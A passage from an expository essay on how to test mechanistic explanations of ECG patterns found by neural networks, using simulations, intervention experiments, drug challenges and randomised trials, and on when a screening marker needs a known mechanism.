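This happens because each lead records a weighted sum of the activity in the whole heart, and different patterns of activity can produce the same sum, as 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 do. Only eight of the 12 leads in a standard ECG are independent, so it provides eight numbers at each moment to describe thousands of pieces of muscle. Using 128 electrodes reduced the average timing error only from 20.1 to 19.0 milliseconds. Adding the anatomical constraint that the impulse enters near the heart's inner surface, where most conduction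 fibres end, reduced the error to 14.6 milliseconds with the standard 12 leads.

Simulations are better for ruling out causes than for confirming them. If a realistic model with scattered fibrosis did not slur the wave in aVL, the fibrosis hypothesis would be doubtful. If it did, researchers would still have to look for the fibrosis in patients and check whether other changes produce the same slur.

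### Changing the body and recording again

The most direct test is to change the proposed process and record the signal before and after. *Integrated multi-modal data analysis for computational modeling* reports that blocking a coronary artery in pigs altered the T wave prominently but left the QRS complex stable. A simulation with damaged tissue and altered potassium channels reproduced the main changes. Because the researchers caused the damage, there is little doubt that it preceded the change in the signal. The T wave is a known feature, but the same design would work for one learned by a neural network.

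For the phenogroups, suitable recordings may already exist. When doctors suspect Brugada syndrome, they sometimes give a drug that blocks sodium channels and watch the ECG. If phenogroup B partly reflects a weak sodium current, the ECG after the drug should lie closer to the centre of B than the ECG before it. Researchers would have to leave the network and the cluster centres unchanged, and compare the shift with the shift between two recordings made without the drug. Even if the ECG did move closer to B, the network might be responding only to the longer intervals, because the drug slows conduction.

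Such an experiment could show that the process produces the pattern. Showing that it also produces the outcome requires intervening on the process and measuring the effect on the outcome, as with the repair in *Cardiac conduction system regeneration prevents arrhythmias after myocardial infarction*. Showing that a treatment suppresses the pattern is not enough, because the outcome may not improve. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra ventricular beats, a known sign of risk, and more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

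Unlike these experiments, a trial that treats the patients a network flags may not show why they are at risk. If doctors randomly gave defibrillators to half of the people with a high score for sudden cardiac death, and fewer people in that half died, the trial would show that flagged people benefit from the device. But a defibrillator can stop a fatal rhythm whether fibrosis, poor blood supply or an inherited channel defect started it, so the result would be compatible with any of these explanations. A failed trial wouldn't refute the fibrosis hypothesis either, since the patients might die of something the device can't treat.

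In *Artificial intelligence and the evolution of the electrocardiogram*, Khera (2026) calls for rigorous randomised trials of AI tools for the ECG. Such trials mostly test whether a tool is useful, and they test a mechanism only if the treatment acts on the proposed process and the hypothesis predicts who will benefit. Lyon and colleagues' work suggests one such trial, of a drug that blocks the late sodium current. This current delays repolarisation, so blocking it might help patients in group 1A but do nothing for those in group 3.

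### Whether a marker needs a mechanism

For screening, the mechanism behind a marker mostly doesn't matter as long as the marker predicts well. If a network flags people for an ultrasound scan, the scan shows whether the ventricle pumps weakly, whatever the network responded to. The hospital needs to know how many cases the network finds and how many healthy people it sends for a scan, and can count both.

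The objection is weaker when doctors want to use a marker in a new population. Phenogroup B's extra risk remained after adjustment among British civil servants (163 deaths) but not among Brazilian public servants (599 deaths). Nobody could have predicted this from the clusters, and without a mechanism it is hard to predict where else they will fail. Testing the marker in each population is still safer than relying on a mechanism, because even a well-understood process may matter more in one population than in another. But such a test can take years when the outcome is death.

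Knowing the mechanism matters most when a doctor is choosing a treatment. A score that flagged groups 1A and 3 as equally risky would give a doctor no reason to prescribe the sodium-current drug to one and not the other. A doctor who saw the long PR intervals in phenogroup B might try to prevent atrial fibrillation by shortening them, but the genetic evidence suggests that this could make atrial fibrillation more likely.
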